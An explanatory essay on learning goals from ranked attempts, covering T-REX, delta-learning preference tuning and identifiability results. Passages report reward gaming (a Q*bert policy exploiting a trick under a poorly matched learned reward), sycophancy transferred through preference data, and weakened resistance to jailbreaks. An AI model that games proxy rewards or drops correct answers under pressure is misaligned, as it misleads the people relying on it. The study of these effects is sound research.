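# Why a ranked series of improving attempts does not settle what the learner is aiming at

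## Inferring a goal from attempts that improve

People who practise a task usually get better at it, and someone watching can often tell what they are trying to do long before they succeed. Machine learning researchers want computers to infer a person's goal from a record of their attempts in a similar way, then use that goal to produce behaviour better than anything in the record. A series of attempts ranked from worst to best seems useful for this because it shows the direction in which the person has been improving, but how far they would want to go in that direction is much less clear.

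Suppose a learner starts at position 0 on a line and walks to the right. The first attempt ends at position 1, the second at position 2 and the third at position 3, and a judge ranks the third best and the first worst. This ranking fits several goals, and the value of position 10 depends on which one the learner has. If the learner wants to get as far to the right as possible, 10 is much better than 3. If the learner wants to reach something at position 4, 10 is worse than every attempt so far. If the path climbs and the learner has to weigh distance against effort, the value of 10 depends on how much effort matters.

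### Goals as numbers

An *attempt*, which most researchers call a trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run at a task, from start to finish. A *policy* is the rule that produces attempts by mapping each state to an action or to probabilities over several actions. A *reward function* represents the goal by giving a number to each state or step. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal defines the agent's goal. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, and a better attempt is one with a higher return. Some researchers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some γ a little below 1, but the walking example does not use discounting.

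It often helps to describe an attempt by a few measured quantities instead of its full sequence of states. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the example of a computer that sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, where the quantities might be the share of the population in a critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. Adding up each quantity over the attempt gives a list of totals called the *feature counts*, written Φ. If the reward function is a weighted sum of the quantities, with weights w, then the return is w·Φ, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. Knowing the goal then means knowing the weights.

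Suppose the learner's path gets steadily steeper, so that the step onto position k takes k units of effort. Each step to the right adds 1 to the return for distance and subtracts c for every unit of effort, so the step onto position k has the reward 1 − ck. An attempt that ends at position 3 takes 3 steps and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units of effort, so its feature counts are (3, 6). With weights (1, −c), its return is 3 − 6c. The observer can measure the steps and the effort but has to infer c, which for simplicity is zero or more.

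### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had already been doing something similar under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

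One reason to infer a reward function from behaviour is that people often cannot write down the one they want, such as a formula for a well-scrambled egg. Another is that a reward function is better than a copy of the behaviour at guiding choices in situations that the record does not contain. Rawat and Rust's economic example is a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little. The economists used drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they wanted, then predicted what they would do under taxes that the country had not tried. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

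Ng and Russell identified a weakness in this inference at the start and named it *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is the function that gives zero reward to everything. It makes all policies equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. Ng and Russell chose to prefer reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which is a sensible rule of thumb but adds no evidence.

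Degeneracy would arise even with a perfect demonstrator, but assuming that the demonstrator is close to perfect causes a different problem. Suppose the observer sees only the learner's third attempt and assumes that the learner did as well as possible. Stopping at 3 is the best choice if the step onto 3 was worth taking (1 − 3c is not negative) and the step onto 4 would not have been (1 − 4c is not positive), so the observer concludes that c lies between 1/4 and 1/3. A machine that optimises the resulting reward function will walk to position 3 and stop there. If the learner actually wanted to go on but was out of breath, the observer has mistaken a physical limit for a preference.

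In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) mainly objected that existing methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal, and so reproduce roughly the demonstrator's level of performance. Some versions tolerate occasional mistakes, but according to Brown and colleagues they are still tied to that level. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe a related fault in the statistical methods, which tend to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, so that a bad habit looks like part of the goal.

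A demonstrator can fall short for ordinary reasons. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with people who know what they want from a robot but cannot physically show it, so the robot's best behaviour may be impossible to demonstrate. Other people are still learning how to do the task, or even what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. If the recommender treats the early choices as an expert's considered choices, it will get the user's taste wrong.

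When Russell posed the problem to artificial intelligence researchers in 1998, he asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) quote this question in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* and observe that the usual approaches came to assume an optimal policy instead. They think observing someone during learning has an advantage because it shows which options the learner dropped and when, as well as the one they settled on. The timing may indicate how bad the dropped options were.

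### What a ranking adds

The simplest way to use unfinished progress is to rank the attempts by quality. Brown and colleagues say that standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that *justifies* the demonstrations, whereas their method, T-REX, looks for one that *explains* the ranking. Every attempt may be poor, as long as some are better than others and the judge can tell which. The judge might compare attempts in pairs or rate each on a scale. Even with ratings, the observer still has to work out what made an attempt good, because a score for a whole attempt measures only how good it was.

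On the climbing path, the judge preferred the third attempt to the second, so the step onto position 3 had a positive reward. This means 1 − 3c > 0, so c is below 1/3. The preference for the second attempt over the first gives only the weaker condition 1 − 2c > 0, so any c with 0 ≤ c < 1/3 remains possible. The *consistent set* is the set of reward functions that order the observed attempts as the ranking does. The *demonstrated frontier* is the best attempt observed, here the one that ended at position 3. The observer has no ranked evidence about anything beyond it.

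A single strict preference in the ranking rules out the degenerate case where every reward is zero, since all attempts would then tie. But the range of c is now wider. Assuming that the learner was optimal put c between 1/4 and 1/3, and dropping that assumption also allows everything below 1/4. I think the wider range is worth accepting, because the narrower one came from a premise that was probably false.

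*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that a total ranking leaves no more ambiguity about the reward function than knowing the optimal policy does. This does not conflict with the example here, because the theorem applies to a ranking of *all* the policies under consideration, including the optimal one. If the judge had ranked attempts that ended at every position up to 10, the order would have determined c fairly precisely. A learner's record does not include all of these attempts, because it ends at the limit of the learner's ability.

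### Preferences with noise

Real judges are not perfectly consistent, particularly when two attempts are close in quality. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in return into a probability. If attempts A and B have returns J(A) and J(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^J(A) / (e^J(A) + e^J(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(J(A) − J(B))).

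Suppose effort does not reduce the return, so that c = 0 and the second and third attempts have returns of 2 and 3. Then e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, and the judge prefers the third attempt with probability 20.1/27.5, or about 73 percent. The probability is one half when the returns are equal and approaches one as the gap grows. The observer fits a reward function by choosing the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable.

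The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the gap between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 103 would also give 73 percent. The model also assumes a particular pattern of error, which may not be how people err. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the model for simulated human judgments, but for labels from a language model they use a noiseless rule, under which the attempt with the higher return always ranks higher.

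Some of the ambiguity that comparisons leave is harmless. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, points out that a comparison shows which of two behaviours is better but nothing about the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward changes neither the rankings nor any decision, since whatever had the highest return before still has it afterwards. An observer can therefore choose the scale by convention.

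### Agreement up to the frontier

The goal remains ambiguous because different reward functions can rank every recorded attempt the same way but differ on attempts nobody has made yet. Four values of c in the consistent set give the following returns on the climbing path.

| Cost of effort, c | Ends at 1 | Ends at 2 | Ends at 3 | Ends at 10 | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | nowhere |
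| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 9 or 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −1 | 4 or 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −6.5 | 3 |

In every row, the third attempt is better than the second, and the second is better than the first. Position 10 is better than all three attempts in the top two rows but worse than the first attempt in the bottom two. Going from position 3 to position 10 takes 7 more steps and 49 more units of effort, so it is an improvement only if 7 − 49c > 0, that is, if c is below 1/7. The ranking shows only that c is below 1/3, so it doesn't settle whether position 10 is better than position 3.

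Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a test for this kind of disagreement. For any two attempts, it finds the largest and smallest difference in return that a member of the consistent set allows. If both have the same sign, every member ranks the two attempts the same way. If the signs differ, the pair is contested. On the climbing path, the difference between ending at 3 and ending at 1 is 2 − 5c, which stays positive for every c below 1/3, so that pair is settled. The difference between 10 and 3 runs from 7 down to about −9.3, so that pair is contested. Even the first step past the frontier, from 3 to 4, is contested, since the difference is 1 − 4c, which can have either sign.

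Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same ranking does not solve this problem. Multiplying the rewards in any row of the table by a large enough number widens the gaps between the three observed attempts until the model predicts the judge's ranking with probability as close to 1 as we like. Every row can fit the record this well, so if a fitting procedure returns one particular value of c, something other than the ranking determined that value.

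A machine can do well without identifying the learner's goal. Kim and colleagues point out that the existing guarantees for ranking methods cover better performance, but not recovery of the reward functions under which the ideal demonstrator would be optimal. Brown, Goo and Niekum count a policy as going beyond the best demonstration if its expected return under the true reward function is higher than that of the best attempt. Suppose that the true c is 0.1, the path ends at position 10, and a machine wrongly assumes that effort carries no penalty. It walks to the end and gets a return of 4.5, against 2.4 for the learner's best attempt, so it surpasses the learner despite being wrong about the goal. If the true c is 0.2, the same machine, given the same ranking, walks to the same place and gets −1.

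## A reward learned from ranked attempts: the method and its record

On the climbing path, the observer knows in advance that only distance and effort matter. In most tasks nobody can list the right quantities, and an attempt may consist of thousands of video frames. Work on inferring a reward function from ranked attempts of this kind began with T-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019. T-REX uses a neural network instead of a list of quantities. Brown and colleagues believed it was the first inverse reinforcement learning method to perform much better than its demonstrations on Atari video games without extra knowledge about the reward.

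### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX starts with a small set of attempts, usually about a dozen, ranked from worst to best. It needs a record of what appeared on the screen but not of which buttons the player pressed.

Twelve attempts make only 66 pairs, too few to train a network well, so T-REX compares short pieces of attempts. It picks two attempts at random, cuts a piece of the same length from each, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked attempt as better. This produces thousands of training examples, though some labels are wrong because a lower-ranked attempt can include stretches of good play. For most of the Atari games, the piece from the better attempt must also start at the same point as the other piece or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than cutting at random, probably in part because it encourages the network to give higher rewards as a game progresses.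 It is sensible to assume that later play deserves more reward in most games, but that assumption comes from how the pieces are chosen, not from the ranking.

The network takes each state s in a piece and outputs a number r̂(s), its estimate of the reward there. Adding these numbers gives the piece a predicted return Ĵ. Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to these returns and adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

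L = −Σ log [ e^Ĵ(B) / (e^Ĵ(A) + e^Ĵ(B)) ].

The sum runs over all the sampled pairs, and B is always the piece from the higher-ranked attempt. If the network predicts a return of 2 for A and 3 for B, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss, but if the predictions are swapped, it adds 1.31. Over many pairs, the network learns to assign higher rewards to states that are common in good attempts than to states that are common in bad ones.

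A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then learns to play the game from scratch, receiving r̂(s) at each step in place of the real score. It can reach states unlike any in the record, where no comparison has tested the network's output. In an earlier method from 2017, a person compared thousands of clips during training, and so could correct the reward as new behaviour appeared. T-REX uses only one ranking, supplied at the start, and receives no further feedback from people.

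### Robots and video games

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. They made the attempts by training a PPO agent on the true reward and saving copies of it as it improved, then ranked the attempts by their true returns. When T-REX learned from the nine worst attempts by HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, its policy covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those attempts. It still crawled as they did, but faster. For a one-legged hopper, the distance rose from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 that PPO reached with the true reward. Ranking the attempts by their order in training instead of their quality gave similar results in most of these tests.

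T-REX did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot. The best of the 40 ranked attempts it learned from covered a distance of 54.6, but T-REX covered 7.3. PPO trained on the true reward reached 182.

The robots' reward also included a hand-written penalty for using large forces at the joints. This penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so that goal must have come from the network. But the ranking on the climbing path did not determine the penalty for effort, and here the experimenters supplied a similar penalty themselves.

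The Atari experiments had no such penalty. For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues used twelve complete playthroughs by copies of a PPO agent saved at different points in its training. They covered up the score and the number of lives left so that the network couldn't simply learn to read the score. The last column of the table gives their assessment of how well the learned reward matched the real score on attempts outside the twelve.

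| Game | Best of the twelve attempts | T-REX policy | Match between learned reward and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | good |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | good |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | good |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | good |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | good |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | weaker |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | poor |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | poor |

T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games. Methods that imitate the demonstrator did much worse. One of them, behavioural cloning from observation, scored below the average attempt in every game. The figures somewhat overstate T-REX's performance, because each is the best of three training runs, and someone who could not see the real score would not have known which run to keep.

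### A high score from the wrong reward

To check whether the network had learned the right goal, Brown and colleagues collected further attempts, including some far better than any it had trained on, and plotted each attempt's predicted return against its true return. If the network had the right goal, predicted return should keep rising with true return beyond the best training attempt, and in five games it did. The Space Invaders screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any of the twelve training attempts.

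T-REX's most striking score was on Q*bert, about 40 times that of the best attempt. The policy had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board, a trick that does not appear in the demonstrations. But the plot for Q*bert showed that the learned reward extrapolated poorly and did not track the real score well, so I would not count this result as evidence that T-REX had learned what the game rewards.

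In Pong, the learned reward favored long, close games rather than winning. Scores run from −21 to 21, so drawing out an even game gives a score near zero. T-REX still lost on average, but its average score of −2 beat the demonstrator's best of −6. In Hero, where the player navigates a maze, blows up walls and rescues people, a poor learned reward led to a score of zero.

Even a good plot leaves some doubt, because it tests the network only on attempts the experimenters collected, while PPO searches for whatever the network rates most highly. A network could rank the collected attempts correctly and still give a high rating to strange behavior that none of them contained.

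The results with human players were also mixed. Brown and colleagues took recordings of novices playing five Atari games, chose twelve per game with different scores, and ranked them by score. T-REX outscored the best novice on Q*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It scored lower than the best novice on Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600), which, like Hero, require the player to get through a maze while balancing several objectives.

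### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

A more recent version of the same idea trains language models, where an attempt is an answer to a prompt. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate good answers, so it can improve the model only if those answers are better than the model's own. *Preference tuning* instead uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. DPO (direct preference optimization), a common algorithm for preference tuning, needs no separate reward network. It treats β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of an answer y, where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀(y) is the probability before training and β is a constant. It minimises the same kind of loss as T-REX, so the reward and the policy change together.

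*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between two paired answers can improve a model even when both are weak. It sets two conditions. The chosen answer must be no better than what the model can already produce, so that imitating it is useless or harmful, and preference tuning on the pair must lead the model to produce better answers than the chosen one.

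Their simplest test defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model produced 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference gave an average of 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the model almost unchanged. An answer with 81 headings is excellent by the experiment's definition of quality, but a reader who simply likes clearly organised answers might also have preferred three headings to two, and would strongly dislike it.

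The large test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it further on answers from much larger models and had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge those answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Training on these pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the developers' data.

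The Qwen result is hard to interpret because the 3-billion model was already better than the student at some tasks. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the student scored 31.2, so the student could have gained by learning from better answers. The result from a pair of Llama teachers is easier to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 75.7 and 44.4, both below the student's 76.0. Preference tuning raised the student's score to 81.5. Imitating the better teacher lowered it to 70.3, according to *Research in the Wild*, a talk by Geng and Lambert (2026) about taking the method from research into practice.

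Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models as teachers and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. The student's performance improved as the gap between the teachers' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student worse, although the chosen answers were better than the rejected ones. Both paired the largest model with another strong model, and training may have pushed the student away from good behaviour in the rejected answers.

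### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that the idea works in a simple setting, logistic regression. A model there is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one. Let α be the cosine of that angle, so that a perfect model has α = 1 and a model that guesses has α = 0. If θ_c and θ_r are the arrows of the stronger and weaker teachers, scaled to length 1, training moves the student on average in the direction

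v = θ_c − θ_r.

The part of v that lies along the ideal arrow has size α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the stronger teacher is better than the weaker one, however bad they both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. At the start of training, those errors do harm only to the extent that they line up with errors the student already makes. The student, with cosine α₀, initially improves if

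(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in v).

In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors hardly overlap, so the condition usually holds. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs will help a student that is right 80 percent of the time, when one teacher is right 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent.

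The same geometry shows why the student has to stop in time. If none of the errors overlap, moving along the improvement direction v raises the student's accuracy from 80 percent to about 80.2 percent at best, and continuing indefinitely lowers it towards 57 percent, which is worse than either teacher.

### What else the student picks up

Developers soon adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes preference tuning on 200,000 prompts. The chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger Qwen model's reasoning had made it worse. After tuning on the pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark, but fell from 83.9 to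 80.6 on a test of following instructions. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate update for each of several weak pairs and merged the updates. With three pairs, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on reasoning benchmarks by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair did.

It is less clear what the students are learning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of mathematical solutions in which the chosen one had the wrong final answer and the rejected one the right answer. Training on these pairs still improved the student, so it cannot have been learning simply to prefer correct answers. All four combinations of right and wrong answers raised its average from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning.

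The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but two models of different sizes also differ in consistent habits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how well these habits can identify the chosen answer when the same two models write every pair. If the larger model uses bullet points in 90 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 40 percent, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75 percent of the time. In the paper's experiments, a small OLMo model gained an average of 4.8 points from judged answers written by many models, but lost an average of 0.14 points when the answers came from a single pair of models. Geng and colleagues had found that a single pair worked as well as judged data for a larger OLMo model, so the method's success seems to depend on the models involved.

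Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced an unwanted habit through the Olmo 3 data. They asked models factual questions and, after a correct answer, told them they were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before preference tuning and 32 percent afterwards. The rate was 35 percent after training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, and 0.6 percent when the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs were swapped. The larger Qwen model gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, yet Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in. Olmo had shifted in the direction of a difference between the two Qwen models that was not visible in their answers.

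Safety can suffer in the same way. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. After Geng and colleagues trained their student to prefer the larger model's answers, the student's score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the expensive Tülu data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the pairing probably explains only part of the fall.

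Rankings of poor attempts have produced much better behaviour many times, in games, robots and language models, but the rankings alone do not explain why. In Breakout, none of the twelve ranked attempts scored more than 32. A reward function that peaks at 32 and falls afterwards would have put them in the same order as the real score, and a machine that optimised it would have stopped at 32. The learned reward function instead led to a score of 221, so something besides the ranking must have favoured it over the one that peaks at 32.

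## What a ranking fixes and what it leaves open

When the reward function is a weighted sum of known quantities, an observer can calculate exactly which goals a ranking rules out. Working through a small example also helps check the theorems about ranked attempts.

### One constraint for each comparison

Suppose a judge prefers attempt P to attempt Q. With weights w, their returns are w·Φ_P and w·Φ_Q, so the preference means that

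w·(Φ_P − Φ_Q) > 0.

The observer can measure the difference in feature counts and has to find w. With two features, a choice of weights is an arrow on a flat page, and the inequality allows every arrow on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface and the allowed side is a *half-space*. Each comparison gives one half-space, and the consistent set is the cone where they all overlap, with its tip at the origin. The scale of the weights makes no difference, so the share of all directions that lie inside the cone is a natural measure of how much the ranking leaves open.

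A ranking of m attempts contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs but gives at most m − 1 independent constraints. If the third attempt is better than the second and the second is better than the first, the third must be better than the first, so comparing those two adds no constraint. The 66 pairs in a T-REX record of twelve playthroughs therefore give at most 11 independent constraints. Comparing short pieces of the playthroughs adds more, but the labels on those pieces are guesses, because the ranking of whole playthroughs does not imply how their pieces rank.

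Eleven constraints are few for a neural network. In their paper on D-REX, a method that makes its own ranking by adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator, Brown and colleagues note that the features can be the outputs of a network's inner layers. The last step of their Atari reward network is a weighted sum of 64 such outputs. Even if these 64 features were already fixed, 11 constraints would leave at least 53 independent ways to change the weights without affecting any comparison.

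### When an improvement is certain

A gardener harvests 1 kilo of tomatoes and 1 of mint in the first year, 2 of each in the second and 3 of each in the third. A judge who knows what the gardener wants ranks the third year best and the first year worst. The feature counts are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the weights w₁ and w₂ are what a kilo of each crop is worth to the gardener. Either weight could be negative. For example, the gardener may be trying to get rid of the mint, which spreads by itself.

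Each harvest differs from the one ranked just below it by (1, 1), so both comparisons give the same constraint, w₁ + w₂ > 0. Half of all directions for w satisfy it. The table shows how three harvests the gardener has not yet achieved compare with the best one so far.

| Possible harvest | Difference from (3, 3) | Better than (3, 3) if | Share of consistent directions that make it better |
|---|---|---|---|
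| A = (5, 2) | (2, −1) | 2w₁ > w₂ | 60% |
| B = (2, 5) | (−1, 2) | 2w₂ > w₁ | 60% |
| C = (4, 4) | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ > 0 | 100% |

Only C is certain to be an improvement on the harvest of (3, 3). Under weights of (1, 3), which fit the ranking, A is worth 11 and the harvest of (3, 3) is worth 12. Under weights of (3, 1), B is worth 11 and the harvest of (3, 3) is again worth 12. The differences of A and B from (3, 3) add up to (1, 1), so every consistent goal makes at least one of them an improvement, but the ranking does not determine which.

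In general, a new attempt is certain to beat the best observed one only if the difference between them is a sum of observed differences, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. Such a sum increases the return under every goal consistent with the ranking, because each observed difference does. If the difference is not such a sum, then by Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, some weights make the new attempt worse and fit the ranking, either exactly or as closely as we like.

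An observer who insists on certainty can therefore only repeat or blend changes that the judge has already approved, so they can't be sure the judge would approve even one more step on the climbing path. The observed steps changed distance and effort by (1, 2) and (1, 3). The next step changes them by (1, 4), which is more effort per unit of distance than any blend of those two.

Suppose the gardener's fourth harvest is (4, 3) and the judge ranks it top. It differs from the third by (1, 0), so w₁ > 0, which means tomatoes have positive value. The allowed directions shrink from an arc of 180 degrees to one of 135. But C is no longer sure to improve on the best harvest, because it has a kilo more mint than (4, 3) and the gardener might not want the mint. C still beats (3, 3).

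### How quickly the possibilities shrink

If every informative comparison halved the consistent set, the fourth harvest would have cut it from 50 percent to 25. Brown and colleagues derive a halving rule of this kind. According to their Corollary 1, the number of random comparisons that is enough to remove x percent of the wrong reward functions is

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)).

Removing 50 percent takes one comparison and removing 75 percent takes two. For 99 percent the formula gives 6.6, so seven are enough.

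The proof assumes that comparisons are drawn at random from all the pairs of attempts the environment allows, and that each comparison is equally likely to eliminate any wrong reward function. The gardener's record satisfies neither assumption. The second comparison repeated the first and eliminated nothing. The third, between the third and fourth harvests, differed in direction from the earlier two by only 45 degrees, so it eliminated a quarter of the remaining directions. The rule predicts that 12.5 percent of directions remain after three comparisons, but 37.5 percent do. When people practise, they often improve in much the same way several times in a row, so real records probably contain many near-repeats.

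Even random comparisons remove a smaller share of the set each time, on average, because weights close to the true ones rank almost every pair the same way. If a candidate set of weights lies at an angle of θ degrees from the true ones, a comparison in a random direction rules it out with probability θ/180, so it remains after k comparisons with probability (1 − θ/180)ᵏ. With two features, all angles are equally common, and the average of this probability is 1/(k + 1). Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5 percent of directions on average, and getting down to 1 percent takes 99. With many features, most candidates are nearly at right angles to the true weights, so the first few comparisons each roughly halve the set, but candidates close to the true weights are still eliminated slowly.

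Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible, and they use noise instead to produce a wide variety of attempts. This adds comparisons among attempts that range from the demonstrator's level down to random behaviour. But D-REX assumes that noise makes performance worse, so it provides no ranked evidence about attempts better than the demonstrator's.

A total ranking leaves no more ambiguity than the optimal policy does (their Proposition 2), because it includes every comparison between the best policy and the others. It therefore imposes all the same constraints and usually some extra ones. The gardener's example shows how much this depends on the ranking being total. Suppose the only possible harvests are the first three and A, B and C, and the true weights are (3, 1), which make A the best.

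| What the observer knows | Share of weight directions left |
|---|---|
| The ranking of the first three harvests | 50% |
| That A is the best of the six | 28.5% |
| The ranking of all six | 7.4% |

The full ranking is the most informative of the three, and the learner's partial ranking is the least. The partial ranking lacks every comparison involving A, B or C, which are the ones that would separate tomatoes from mint.

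### A guarantee that depends on unseen states

Brown and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a machine is sure to do better than the demonstrator. Let ε(s) be the error in the learned reward at state s, meaning the true reward minus the learned one. The weights must be small enough that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The machine's expected return, measured by the true reward, then exceeds the average return of the demonstrations if

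J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2 · max|ε(s)| / (1 − γ).

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest gap between any of the machine's feature counts and the same count for the best policy, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the last term is 200 times the largest reward error. With an error of 0.05 in even a single state, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the demonstrations fall more than 10 short of the best return.

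It makes sense that a poor demonstrator is easier to beat and that a more accurate reward function helps. But the maximum error is taken over all states, including those past the frontier, where a ranking doesn't limit it. In Breakout, the reward function that peaks at 32 could match the real score throughout the record and be arbitrarily wrong beyond it.

Limiting the maximum to the recorded states would not repair the theorem, because its proof uses the errors only in states that the best policy and the machine's policy visit. If both policies go past the frontier, nobody has measured the errors that matter most.

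### Order and size

Proposition 1 in the same paper concerns someone who chooses the best of three actions. An observer who sees only that choice can explain it with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, even if one of the rejected actions is far worse than the other. If the environment then changes so that the chosen action leads to a different outcome, these rewards give a machine no basis for choosing between the tolerable outcome and the terrible one. Ranking all three actions solves this problem, because the learned rewards must then be in the right order.

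A ranking of outcomes does not fix how far apart their rewards are. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 give the same ranking as rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1,000. The difference matters when chance is involved. Suppose a machine must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst. It should take the coin flip if the worst outcome has a reward of 0.4, but not if that reward is −1,000.

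In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data is unlimited. They treat two reward functions as indistinguishable if both would produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the indistinguishable functions lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

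One harmless change to the reward is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a credit h(s) and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Each credit is added on arrival at a state and subtracted on departure, so in an endless discounted attempt all the credits cancel except the starting state's. The returns of all attempts from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and the gaps between them don't change.

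In the table, "noisy" means that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and "noiseless" means that the judge always prefers the higher return.

| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves free |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible pieces of attempts (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of all complete attempts (Theorem 3.9) | Shaping with equal credit for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
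| Noiseless comparisons of all possible pieces (Theorem 3.10) | Rewards for impossible steps and the overall scale; in some environments, also any change that keeps rewards in order and zeros at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of all complete attempts (Theorem 3.11) | At least the same shaping, the scale and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Choices between gambles over complete attempts (Theorem 3.12) | Exactly the same shaping, the scale and rewards for unreachable steps |

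Oddly, a judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are more common when two returns are close, so their frequency shows how close the returns are. The proof of Theorem 3.8 compares a single step with an empty piece, whose return is zero. If the judge prefers the step with probability P, its reward is

R = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P)),

where β measures how consistent the judge is. With β = 1 and P = 73 percent, the reward is about 1. A noiseless judge would prefer the step every time, whether its reward was 1 or 100.

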